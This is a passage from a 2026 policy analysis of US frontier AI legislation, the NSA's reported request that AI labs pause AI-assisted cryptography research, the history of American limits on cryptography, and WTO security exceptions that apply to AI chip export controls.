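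Neither California nor New York can stop a release. Their laws require a company to write a safety plan and let the state punish it for not following that plan, so a company with a weak plan can comply by following it. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) argues that how California carries out its law will affect AI governance well beyond the state. That is likely as long as Congress has not passed a law, because the largest American laboratories are in California and are unlikely to keep a separate safety plan for each state.

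### From overriding the states to keeping their laws

Congress began 2026 with the idea that a federal law should replace state AI laws. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act that would have blocked state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). DLA Piper thought the draft could override all three state frontier laws. That same week, a frontier developer proposed that Congress copy the state laws into federal law and then bar the states from adding to them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls this plan "reverse federalism".

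Obernolte and Trahan then joined Scott Franklin, a Republican, on a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act of July 2026. It would have set uniform national rules for independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with stricter duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that 11 AI bills had left committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor.

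Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might have made dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they are now. If he is right, the draft is hard to reconcile with the company's statement in June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent statutory process.

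In early December, two stronger proposals and a revised FRONTIER Act appeared. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | SAFE AI Act, draft | MONITOR Act |
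|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Rep. Trahan (Democrat) | Reps. Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Sen. Schiff (Democrat) |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations |
| Basis for a decision | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Standards set by the government | Approval needed before each release |
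| Who can block a model | The federal government | The commerce secretary | The federal government, by withholding a licence |
| Stronger state laws | Survive | Survive | Survive |

An independent verification organisation is a private auditor that the government licenses to judge whether a model is safe. *Check Before Launch*, from the centrist think tank Third Way, supports mandatory vetting and considers both CAISI and such auditors workable. Private auditors can hire faster than a government agency and pay better. But if developers choose and pay the auditors, the auditors have a reason to be lenient, and the regulator has to check their work. The SAFE draft avoids this conflict of interest but needs many public employees with rare skills. The EU AI Office, with 38 people on its safety team, shows how hard such employees are to find.

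The FRONTIER Act is awkward because it would give officials the power to block a model but set no binding standards. Officials could stop a model without having told developers in advance what would be acceptable, which is the main complaint about the present system. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would turn the administration's current practice into a formal licence. If so, developers would at least have a statute to consult.

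Any of these bills would probably make it easier for developers to challenge the government's decisions. A company can normally challenge a federal regulator's decision in court, and judges can overturn it if it is arbitrary or lacks evidence. The 2018 export control act exempts export decisions from most of that review. Unless Congress writes a similar exemption into a safety law, a developer whose model the commerce secretary blocked would have better recourse than Anthropic had in June.

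The SAFE draft goes furthest. Government evaluators would test models both before a company used them internally and before it sold them, which would close the gap that European and Chinese rules leave for unreleased models. Developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions against third parties. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models become more capable and require a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let it forbid fully automated AI research.

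The bill's weakness is that most of its duties would start only 18 months after enactment, or in mid-2028 if it became law in early 2027. Its emergency powers to halt a model would begin almost at once. Only one Republican supports the bill so far. Democrats will control Congress from January, but to enact it they would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses.

### Duty of care and emergency orders

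*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators from both parties were close to introducing a safety bill. One Senate draft relies on a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. A judge or jury usually decides whether such a duty was met, based on evidence from both sides, and the loser can appeal. State law normally remains in force unless Congress expressly overrides it or it conflicts with federal law.

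A duty of care adapts well to new dangers because nobody has to list them in advance. It also puts little burden on a careful company. But courts generally act after somebody has been hurt, which would be too late if a model had helped shut down a hospital network. Judges would also need some idea of what a reasonable laboratory does, so the duty works best alongside published standards.

The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the summer, addresses the opposite case, in which officials cannot wait for a trial. An emergency shutdown order has to rest on whatever evidence the government holds, and some of it will be wrong, so checks on the order have to follow quickly. Conner wants any emergency power to be temporary, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional vote to cancel the order. If such a law had existed in June, the Commerce Department could have suspended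 Fable 5 for everyone on the stated ground that its safeguards had failed, without treating the problem as one of foreign access. The department would also have had to show its evidence to a judge.

### Safety law compared with export controls

Graylin and Rosenwasser argued in July 2026 that domestic safety law would do more than export controls. That year's incidents support their argument for harm that begins in an American company. No foreigner took part in the Hugging Face intrusion. Requiring licences to export chips or models would not have prevented it, but a rule on isolating dangerous tests might have. The bypass of Fable 5 worked for Americans as well as foreigners. Safety law can also require good protection for model weights, whereas an export control forbids taking them abroad, which a thief is unlikely to obey.

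The claim fails for models built outside the United States. When Moonshot released Kimi K3, no American testing law could have applied to it. Congress could forbid American companies to host such a model, but anyone could still download it. Chip controls at least make the next version slower or more expensive to train.

The two kinds of measure can also depend on each other, since a testing law would require companies to use some of the time that chip controls may give them for safety work. The connection is closest for the SAFE draft's limits on the growth of capabilities. A two-week test barely shortens a three-month lead, because the developer can keep training its next model during the test. A rule that slowed training for a year would use up that lead several times over unless Chinese developers slowed down too. The race argument is therefore weak against tests and incident reports and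 much stronger against limits on capability growth. Supporters of such limits need either an agreement with Beijing or a reason to think that losing the lead is the smaller danger.

### Large firms and network defenders

A common objection to licensing is that it protects the companies that already have licences. In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, a scholar at the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that government vetting could become a "competitive moat" around today's leaders. On this view, industry standards based on experience would be slower and messier to develop but would adapt better as the technology changes.

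The objection is reasonable as a general rule, and the history of licensed trades supports it, but it is weaker here because the proposals target the biggest developers. Franklin defended the original FRONTIER Act as covering only "the handful of companies" at the frontier, and California reserves its stricter duties for firms with more than $500 million in revenue. A start-up below these thresholds would face few of the duties until it caught up with the biggest developers, and by then its models would be as dangerous as theirs.

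Today's informal review probably favours large firms more than a statute would. OpenAI could send experts to Washington at short notice and had a chief executive whom officials already knew. A small laboratory would have had neither advantage, and a lawyer could not have helped it read the rules, which were secret. The six companies in the accord are also writing the first standards that auditors will use.

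OpenAI's complaint about defenders deserves more weight, because a delay keeps a new tool from the people who repair software while attackers keep using the tools they already have. But a staged release also gives the chosen defenders a head start over criminals, who get the model only when the public does. The order calls for helping rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, including with access to covered models where appropriate, and for setting up a clearinghouse to find flaws and distribute repairs. A small hospital has no one who can use a frontier model to search its own code, so it gains more if the companies that write its software are among the partners. There were about 20 places, so most of those companies were left out, and neither they nor the hospitals could find out how to apply.

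## Restricting research: the US National Security Agency and AI work on cryptography

Under Executive Order 14409, the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which new models qualify for a voluntary government review before release. In late 2026, news organisations reported that the agency had also asked AI companies to stop one kind of research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and passwords secret. Such a request goes further than a chip control or a release review because it limits what researchers may find out, even if they never publish or sell the result.

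### Why encryption is hard to repair

When a browser shows a padlock on a bank's website, the customer's device and the bank's server have agreed on a secret key over a line that anyone could be listening to. Ben-Sasson (2026) explains in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* that such connections rest on very hard mathematical puzzles. Public-key cryptography, the branch that lets strangers agree on a key, uses calculations that are easy in one direction and extremely slow in reverse. A computer can multiply two large prime numbers in an instant, but no published method lets an ordinary computer recover the primes from a large enough product in any useful time.

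Nobody has proved that the reverse calculation has to be slow. Cryptographers rely on it because skilled people have tried for decades to find a fast method and failed. Pimpale (2026), in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, warned in September that AI might find one. Large quantum computers would also make some of these calculations fast, so the federal standards body NIST has approved "post-quantum" methods based on different problems, though many organisations have not yet installed them.

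A software company can often repair an ordinary flaw within days, but a weakness in the mathematics of an encryption method affects every product that relies on it, and thousands of organisations have to replace the method separately. Replacement also doesn't protect messages that have already been copied, so an embassy that installs a new method in 2027 can't secure a diplomatic cable that a rival copied in 2020. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a press release of 2 December in which the NSA warned that adversaries already collect encrypted information to decrypt later.

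Publishing the details of a weakness helps both defenders and attackers. Engineers learn which systems to replace first, and cryptographers can check that the replacement doesn't share the fault. Attackers learn where to look. Even announcing that a weakness exists, without the details, helps attackers somewhat, because a rival agency learns that the search is worth funding. The NSA has an interest on both sides because it both protects systems and breaks codes.

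How much to publish therefore depends partly on who still uses the method. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two results its researchers obtained with a Claude model. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures. The other concerned a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected a system in use. Willison (2026) quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought the timing could not have been better, because the world is still choosing its new methods and can drop the bad ones. The later findings, which the companies reported privately to the government, affect cryptography that people rely on now.

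### The reported pause

VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, traces the dispute to private talks that began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration then asked them to pause. VandeHei names no sources for this and says it is unclear whether all of them did.

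*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters story, cites two unnamed people who said that all three companies had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. They said Google's work had almost stopped in November, and one of them said Anthropic's had been on hold since October. They also said the NSA was considering rules that would require people in the AI industry to have US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, give the agency a first look at significant code-breaking results, and have companies limit what paying customers could do to find weaknesses. Reuters could not determine whether these rules would be binding or who would enforce them.

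The NSA responded on 8 December, telling Axios that it "is not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports" (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). The agency said that foreign intelligence services were targeting the companies' models, research and people, and that it was helping to defend them while "advancing research that improves national security". As quoted, it neither confirmed nor denied asking for a pause, and an official could have sincerely made this statement even after asking three companies to stop one line of work.

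The closest thing to on-the-record confirmation comes from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said on a podcast that the government had correctly claimed the right to decide "who sees what when" in this field. He was defending the government's authority, though, and did not mention a pause in the quoted remarks.

| Claim | Who makes it | Status on 8 December |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies reported weaknesses in cryptography now in use | US agencies and the companies | Confirmed by both |
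| The administration asked for a pause | VandeHei; unnamed sources in Geo News | Reported; the NSA's statement leaves it open |
| Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all paused | Unnamed sources in Geo News | Reported; VandeHei is unsure about all three |
| Clearances and a first look for the NSA | Unnamed sources in Geo News | Reported as proposals |
| OpenAI and Anthropic restricted access to their findings | The two companies | Confirmed by the companies |

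Anthropic published further cryptographic results on 30 November, at least a month into its reported pause. It may have finished that work earlier, so this doesn't disprove the report, but any pause evidently allowed some publication. No account mentions a law behind the request. Companies could presumably refuse, although the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic in June gave them all a reason to stay on good terms with the government.

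### The joint statement of 5 December

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published the same statement. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. By their account, the weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public.

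The companies say they have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They are adding safeguards to prevent their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They plan to move their systems to post-quantum encryption in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now, and their critical systems sooner.

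Only the last commitment has a date, and outsiders would find the others hard to check. The companies announce no pause, and they endorse the view that slowing legitimate research won't keep adversaries from similar discoveries, which suggests that someone had proposed slowing it. Yet safeguards on internal models could slow research if they stop a company's own cryptographers from using its best tool.

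The companies also say they test models' cryptographic skill before release to learn what the models can do. The EU's AI Act requires this kind of safety testing for systemic risks. If a pause covered such tests, a company might release a model without knowing how good it was at breaking codes, and a security restriction would have displaced a safety measure. The reports don't make clear whether the pause covered these tests.

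### Time to replace weak systems

Keeping a weakness in an encryption method secret gives defenders time to replace the method. Banks, hospitals and ministries need months or years to do this, and an attacker who learned of the weakness could exploit it until they finished. Engineers can install a replacement without knowing how the old method fails. This is a good reason to withhold the details for a while, and prominent critics of the reported pause accept it. Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, calls responsible disclosure essential when a discovery threatens systems in use (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026).

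Stopping the research needs a further justification, and the most convincing one is the risk of theft. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' work and use it to make progress of its own. The companies largely oversee their own security. If the research stops, it produces no new results for spies to steal. But if theft is the reason, the pause should end once the laboratories are secure enough, and the government could define that standard without revealing anything about the mathematics.

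Replacing the vulnerable systems also suggests an end date for secrecy. If two large AI companies can move their systems by mid-2027, a hospital might need several years longer. Eventually, though, most of the important systems will have changed, and the old weakness will matter much less. Secrecy with no end date protects the NSA's ability to read old messages at least as much as it protects the public.

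### Rediscovery and uninformed defenders

Others may find the same weaknesses. Two companies have already made such discoveries separately within a few months. In an older example from 1973, Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, devised a public-key method that the agency kept secret until 1997. Three researchers at MIT found essentially the same method in 1977 and published it.

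The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." An unnamed source in Geo News said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months and cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind. If that gap also holds for cryptography, the pause has used up about two-thirds of it. That is a big assumption, because code-breaking on this scale may need more computing power than Chinese laboratories have available. Even if a rival will eventually develop the same capability, a six-month delay could help a bank that is halfway through replacing its systems, so Soghoian's objection is much stronger against lasting controls than against short ones.

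Goldwasser's main argument is that experts trust a cryptographic method because many people have attacked it in public and failed, so she would restrict what researchers disclose without slowing what they discover. She founded a company that sells encryption products, which her article discloses, but her point about public testing is standard in the field. It matters especially for the new standards, because governments want everyone to move to post-quantum methods, and a fault in those would do far less damage if found now than after the move. Anthropic's November results concerned lattices, the mathematical structures behind several of the new methods. Goldwasser judges that the proposed attack would need quantum computers of astronomical size to threaten systems in use today, a useful assessment that was possible because someone did the research and published it.

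Defenders have had to act on very little information. On 2 December, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House cyber office announced that discoveries by AI companies affected some systems in use, which they didn't name, but posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed but couldn't give all the details. He advised assuming that the problem covers anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves, the two most common families of public-key methods (quoted in Tsai). The price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. Geller reported on the confusion the next day in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (2026).

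In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) wants the government to brief cryptographers, let them talk, and have NIST speak for it publicly instead of the NSA. He also criticises as tilted the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which US agencies weigh whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for spying. The proposed first look would worsen this conflict between disclosure and spying. For some period, only the laboratory and the country's main code-breaking agency would know about a weakness, and the agency would have a reason to prolong it.

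### Earlier American limits on cryptography

In April 1978 the US Patent Office ordered George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, to keep secret an encryption device he had tried to patent. The office acted at the NSA's request under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, and Davida faced up to two years in prison if he disclosed the invention. His university protested publicly, and the government withdrew the order within about two months.

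The 1951 act covers only patent applications, so the NSA couldn't use it against scientific papers. In 1977 an agency employee suggested that publishing cryptography research might break the arms export rules. But in 1978 the Justice Department told the president's science adviser that using those rules to stop private researchers from publishing their ideas would violate the First Amendment, which protects free speech.

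The agency then tried persuasion. In 1981 a study group of the American Council on Education recommended that researchers send papers on cryptography to the NSA before publishing them. The NSA could ask for changes, and an advisory committee would hear disputes. No statute required this, and authors remained free to publish. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. The scheme faded as the field grew, but it never formally ended. In 1989 Xerox agreed to hold back a paper by one of its cryptographers, Ralph Merkle, after the NSA objected. Copies had already gone to reviewers, and one ended up on the internet.

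President Ronald Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), issued in September 1985, limited how federal agencies could restrict scientific research. It followed several years of government attempts to limit foreigners' access to American research. The directive protects "fundamental research", meaning basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. If national security requires control over federally funded work of this kind, the government should classify it. If the work is not classified, agencies may impose only the restrictions set out in statutes. The George W. Bush administration reaffirmed the policy in 2001. But researchers cannot enforce a presidential directive in court, and any president can revoke it.

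The longest dispute was over software. Into the 1990s, the State Department licensed encryption exports under the Arms Export Control Act, as it did weapons exports, and companies could generally sell abroad only versions with short, weak keys. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued in 1995 after learning that he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. A federal judge held that source code is speech and that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint (a requirement to get permission before speaking). The government moved most of the controls to the Commerce Department in 1996, but an appeals panel also ruled for Bernstein in 1999.

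That appeals ruling is not a binding precedent, because the full court withdrew it to rehear the case. In January 2000, before the rehearing, the Commerce Department relaxed its rules. People could now put encryption source code online after notifying the government, and companies could export strong encryption products much more easily. Foreign competitors were already selling such products, and American software firms had lobbied hard for the change. In 2015, fifteen years after the rules were relaxed, researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak encryption designed for export, which left visitors less secure.

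### What carries over to AI laboratories

The closest precedent is another company secret. In the 1970s, IBM researchers designing a cipher that became the US government's standard knew of a powerful general method for analysing ciphers. They strengthened their design against it and, after discussions with the NSA, kept the method secret. Academics published it only around 1990. The secrecy lasted some fifteen years, compared with four for Cocks's method, so rediscovery isn't always quick. Users of the IBM cipher were protected from the method throughout, but designers elsewhere who didn't know about it built ciphers that proved weak against it.

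IBM had to keep a secret that a few employees knew. An AI laboratory also has the model that made the discovery, and anyone with enough access to it might reproduce the result or find others. Besides withholding the paper, the laboratory therefore has to guard the model's weights and monitor how people use it, as the two companies say they are doing. The secret may also not last as long as IBM's, since other developers will build equally capable models and some may release the weights.

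The 1990s controls failed partly because banks, shops and ordinary users wanted strong encryption and foreign firms were willing to sell it. Apart from researchers, the main customers for methods of breaking encryption are spies and criminals, so the government will face less commercial pressure to back down this time. Geller's *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (2026) reports objections from industry, but on the ground that controls on research would harm national security.

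People were also able to resist the earlier restrictions. Davida knew what he was forbidden to say, and his university supported him. Bernstein wanted to publish and could ask a judge to let him. A company that privately agrees to a request has no reason to sue, and people who never hear about a result can't complain that it was withheld. If the NSA's proposals became binding, a company or one of its employees could raise the free speech argument again. The argument would apply best to a ban on publishing, and it is much less certain that the Constitution also protects running a model to search for weaknesses.

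The protection for fundamental research covers little of the laboratories' work. NSDD-189 excludes proprietary research by definition, and its main limits on government restrictions apply to federally funded research. The export regulations have a similar exemption, but researchers lose it if they accept limits on publication for commercial or security reasons. A laboratory that keeps a result secret at the NSA's request might therefore make that result easier to control, and explaining it to a foreign colleague in the United States might count as a deemed export.

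In January 1987 three Israeli scientists received an American secrecy order on a method for proving one's identity, although they had done the work in Israel and already presented it publicly. The US government soon withdrew the order. According to one of the sources in Geo News, some non-American cryptographers now face the prospect that the US government will classify their own work and forbid them to see it. American AI companies employ such experts all over the world.

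A clearance rule would also need a firmer legal basis than a request does. The presidential order on classification applies to information that the government owns, produces or controls, and a company's private mathematics doesn't obviously qualify. The government could pay for the research and classify it under a contract, or ask Congress for a statute. For now it seems to be relying on consent, as it did in 1981. But the 1981 scheme had published terms and a committee to hear disputes, and authors could still refuse publicly.

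## International rules: the security exception in trade law and proposals for shared oversight

Most security restrictions on AI fall on foreigners, who are unlikely to overturn them in the courts of the country that imposed them. Their governments can complain to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose 166 members have accepted limits on how they restrict trade with one another. The main limits for goods are in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) of 1947. Article XI forbids members to restrict exports through licences, and Article I forbids them to treat buyers in one member country better than buyers in another. A control on exports of AI chips to China breaks both rules unless an exception covers it.

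### The safety exception and the security exception

Article XX(b) excuses measures that are necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health. A government that relies on it must prove that its measure qualifies. WTO judges weigh how important the aim is, how much the measure contributes to it and how much it restricts trade, then ask whether a less restrictive measure would have worked as well. Even a necessary measure fails if the government applies it in a way that discriminates arbitrarily between countries or uses it to disguise a restriction on trade.

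In 2001, WTO judges upheld a French ban on asbestos because the evidence that asbestos causes cancer was strong and Canada's alternative, careful handling, would not have protected builders and repair workers. In 2007, they ruled against Brazil over its ban on imported retreaded tyres. They accepted that the ban was necessary, since discarded tyres collect rainwater where mosquitoes that spread dengue breed, but Brazil had exempted its neighbours in the Mercosur trade bloc for reasons unrelated to preventing disease.

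A safety rule that treats foreign and domestic developers alike may not need the security exception. The testing duties in the EU's AI Act apply equally to French and American developers, so a foreign government would struggle to show that the duties breach trade law.

Article XXI(b), the security exception, lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" if the action relates to nuclear materials, relates to trade in arms or other goods that supply a military, or is taken in time of war "or other emergency in international relations". The member doesn't have to try a milder measure first or treat countries alike, and Article XXI(a) lets it withhold information that it considers sensitive. During the 1947 negotiations, an American delegate said that the exception must not be so tight that it blocked real security measures,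 or so broad that countries could use it for commercial ones. China's complaint about "overstretching" security reflects much the same worry about breadth.

### How far judges may check a security claim

According to a course reader from the Jean Monnet Program, no dispute panel interpreted Article XXI, the GATT's security exception, until 2019. When Czechoslovakia complained about American export licences in 1949, the GATT's members voted 17 to 1 for the United States. In the 1980s a panel of experts took up the dispute over the American embargo on Nicaragua, on the condition that it would not examine the United States' reasons for the embargo.

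Russia stopped Ukrainian lorries and trains from crossing its territory on the way to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, and argued that a WTO panel had no power to review a security measure. The panel disagreed in *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019). Herbert Smith Freehills' *Landmark ruling on the WTO national security exception* explains that a state decides for itself whether its action is necessary, but a panel may check whether the action really serves essential security interests and whether one of the circumstances listed in the exception exists.

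*The Russia – Traffic in Transit Panel Report* (2019), a commentary on a trade law blog, describes a good deal of scrutiny for the listed circumstances and a lighter test of good faith for the rest. Under the lighter test, the government must name the interest it is protecting, and the measure must be "not implausible" as a way to protect it. The further the situation is from war, the more detail the government must give about the interest.

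The panel defined an emergency broadly enough to include "heightened tension or crisis", the Canadian Bar Association reports. It cited the collapse in relations between Russia and Ukraine since March 2014 and UN General Assembly resolutions on the conflict. The situation was so close to war that Russia won even though it had explained its reasons only vaguely.

In 2020 another panel found that Saudi Arabia had failed even the lighter test on one of two measures. Saudi Arabia had broken off relations with Qatar in 2017, and a pirate broadcaster called beoutQ then began showing sports coverage that belonged to the Qatari network beIN. Saudi authorities did not prosecute beoutQ, and they kept beIN from hiring Saudi lawyers to sue it. The panel applied the matching security exception in the WTO's agreement on intellectual property. It accepted that there was an emergency, and it accepted the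 obstacle to hiring lawyers because the break was meant to end dealings with Qataris. But it found no rational link between Saudi security and the failure to prosecute, which also hurt rights holders from countries that had no part in the quarrel.

The United States lost at the stricter stage. In 2018 it had imposed tariffs of 25 percent on steel and 10 percent on aluminium, arguing that cheap imports were ruining industries that its military needed. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey complained. In December 2022 the panels ruled that an emergency must be comparable to a war in its effect on international relations, and that a worldwide glut of steel did not qualify. Later that month a panel rejected an American rule requiring goods from Hong Kong to be labelled "China". The panel required something near a breakdown in relations, and the United States and Hong Kong were still cooperating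 on too many things to meet that standard.

| Ruling | Emergency? | Plausible link to security? | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, transit (2019) | Yes | Yes | Members adopted the report |
| Saudi Arabia, piracy (2020) | Yes | Yes for the obstacle to hiring lawyers; no for the failure to prosecute | Saudi Arabia appealed; the two countries ended the dispute in 2022 |
| United States, metals (2022) | No | Not reached | The United States appealed and doubled the steel tariff in 2025 |
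| United States, Hong Kong labels (2022) | No | Not reached | The United States appealed |

The United States rejects these rulings. It argues that the words "which it considers" apply to the entire clause, so a panel can only note that a government has invoked it. This position has some merit, because panellists rarely see intelligence, and a state that believes its survival is at stake will ignore them anyway. But if invoking the clause were enough, the negotiators would have had no reason to list the circumstances in which it applies. The American reading would also protect China's rare-earth rules of October 2025, to which the United States objected strongly.

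### China's complaint about the chip controls

China began its case against the US chip controls by requesting WTO consultations on 12 December 2022, three days after the rulings on metals. The dispute, *United States – Measures on Certain Semiconductor and Other Products* (DS615, 2022), covers services, investment measures and intellectual property as well as goods.

In the request, China argued that the United States had over-generalised the concept of national security and stretched its export controls too far, as Kanth (2022) reported in *Trade*. The Chinese commerce ministry added that the controls threatened the stability of global supply chains, according to Inquirer Business' *China starts WTO dispute against U.S. chip export curbs* (2022). The harm to suppliers and customers, though real, doesn't answer a security defence, because almost every embargo harms somebody's supply chain.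 The charge of overstretching is more useful to China because it amounts to claiming that the controls fall outside the circumstances listed in Article XXI.

A spokesman for the US Trade Representative (USTR), quoted in TechNode's *China seeks shelter from WTO against US chip sanctions* (2022), responded that the controls concerned national security and that the WTO was "not the appropriate forum" for such issues. USTR repeated this position when Taiwan asked to join the consultations, citing its large share of the chip industry. USTR's page on the case, *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*, lists its status as "Pending".

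WTO rules let a complainant ask for a panel after 60 days of failed talks, but winning would gain China little. The United States has blocked appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has had too few members to hear appeals since December 2019. Members cannot adopt a panel report while an appeal is pending, and without an adopted report the winner has no authority to retaliate. A losing government can therefore end a case by appealing to a body with no judges, as Saudi Arabia and the United States have done. China, the EU and several dozen others have agreed to use arbitrators for appeals among themselves, but the United States has not joined.

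The lack of a working appeals body also leaves the law unsettled. The 2019 panel counted "heightened tension" as an emergency, while the 2022 panels required something like a war or a near-breakdown in relations. An appeals body would have had to choose between these tests, and the choice might decide a case about chips. Governments that expect no remedy from the WTO also have more reason to retaliate on their own authority, as China says it did with rare earths.

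### An AI chip under both exceptions

In 2023, the United States required a licence to sell Nvidia's H100 chip to China and presumed that it would refuse, while the same chip could go to Britain without much trouble. This clearly breaches Articles I and XI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), so its legality depends on whether one of the agreement's exceptions applies.

Under Article XX(b), the American government would first have to show a danger to life, for example that a model trained on such chips could help attackers shut down hospitals. It has some evidence, including the July 2026 test of Kimi K3's hacking skills, but far less than the decades of medical studies on asbestos. It would then have to show that the licence reduces the danger. The judges in the tyre case accepted that a measure may contribute to its goal slowly and in part, so delaying Chinese training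 runs might be enough. China would propose a milder measure, such as selling the chips to buyers who agree to test their models. American lawyers could fairly reply that nobody could verify the tests in Shanghai.

The rule against arbitrary discrimination would be much harder to satisfy. The United States could argue that it can prosecute misuse at home, but it has no federal testing law. Like Brazil, it would be treating the same danger differently in different places, so the licence would probably not qualify as a safety measure.

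Article XXI requires less justification, provided that one of its listed circumstances applies. The nuclear clause fits chip controls poorly, because a chip that helps to design a warhead is not itself nuclear material. The emergency clause is a weak justification while the US and Chinese presidents are meeting several times a year and extending a trade truce, though a Chinese attack on Taiwan would change that immediately.

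The clause on military supply fits the export licence best. It covers goods traded "directly or indirectly for the purpose of supplying a military establishment". A sale to one of the Chinese supercomputing centres that the Bureau of Industry and Security linked to nuclear weapons work would easily qualify, but a sale to a Chinese hospital would qualify only if the panel accepted the American argument that China's mixing of civilian and military research makes every buyer suspect. The four rulings were about emergencies, so nobody knows how broadly a panel would read "indirectly".

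If the licence got past that point, it would only have to pass the plausibility test, and keeping the best chips from a possible enemy plainly does. The conditions that the United States added for the H200 in January 2026 might fail it, because it is hard to see how serving American customers first keeps chips from the Chinese army. The Saudi ruling shows that a panel can assess a government's measures separately and reject one of them.

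A government that defends the licence as a safety measure in a trade dispute is likely to lose, but it has a fair chance if it defends the licence as a security measure. Trade law therefore gives governments a reason to call an AI danger a security matter even when their real concern is safety, because they have to prove less about the danger and don't have to restrict their own developers.

A chip rule designed for safety could still survive a WTO challenge. In 2001, WTO judges allowed the United States to bar shrimp from countries whose protections for sea turtles were not comparable to its own, after it had made the rule flexible and tried in good faith to negotiate. "Chips for Peace" proposes a similar arrangement, in which states that regulate frontier AI would withhold chips from those that do not. Members would need real safety rules at home and would have to admit any country that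 adopted equivalent ones.

### When the product is access to a model

On the usual view, a customer abroad who uses a model over the internet is buying a service, so the WTO's General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) applies instead of the GATT. The GATS exceptions are nearly the same as the GATT's. One covers measures necessary to protect life or health, and the security clause mentions services for "provisioning a military establishment".

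The more important difference is in the obligations. The GATS has no general ban on export restrictions like the one in Article XI of the GATT. Its main commitments protect foreign companies that sell services and do much less for foreign customers who want to buy them. The German government would have had very little basis for a complaint on behalf of a bank that lost access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and the United States might not have needed an exception.

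A foreign seller would have a better case. Suppose a Canadian company had built Fable 5 into a product it sold in the United States. The June order, as written, would have taken the model from the Canadian company but not from its American competitors. The United States has promised equal treatment for many computer services, and the WTO's judges held in a 2005 dispute over online gambling that such promises can cover services delivered over the internet. Canada could have argued that the order broke the promise, and the United States would have had to rely on the security clause against a close ally.

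The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres targets a service, the rental of computing power, but it works through licences for shipping chips, so the GATT still applies. Both Malaysia and China could therefore complain. The United States would have to argue that a server in Malaysia indirectly supplies the Chinese army, a link one step less direct than in the hospital case.

Model weights sent abroad as a file are hard to classify under trade law because WTO members have never agreed whether such digital products are goods or services. It is therefore unclear whether the ban on export restrictions applies to them. Under current rules, governments have the most freedom to restrict AI provided as an online service, which is how most people use it.

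### The call for a UN framework

Trade judges can rule only on whether a restriction breaks a trade commitment, so they can't decide whether a model is safe or require anyone to test it. In November 2026, governments made three attempts to start judging and testing the safety of models.

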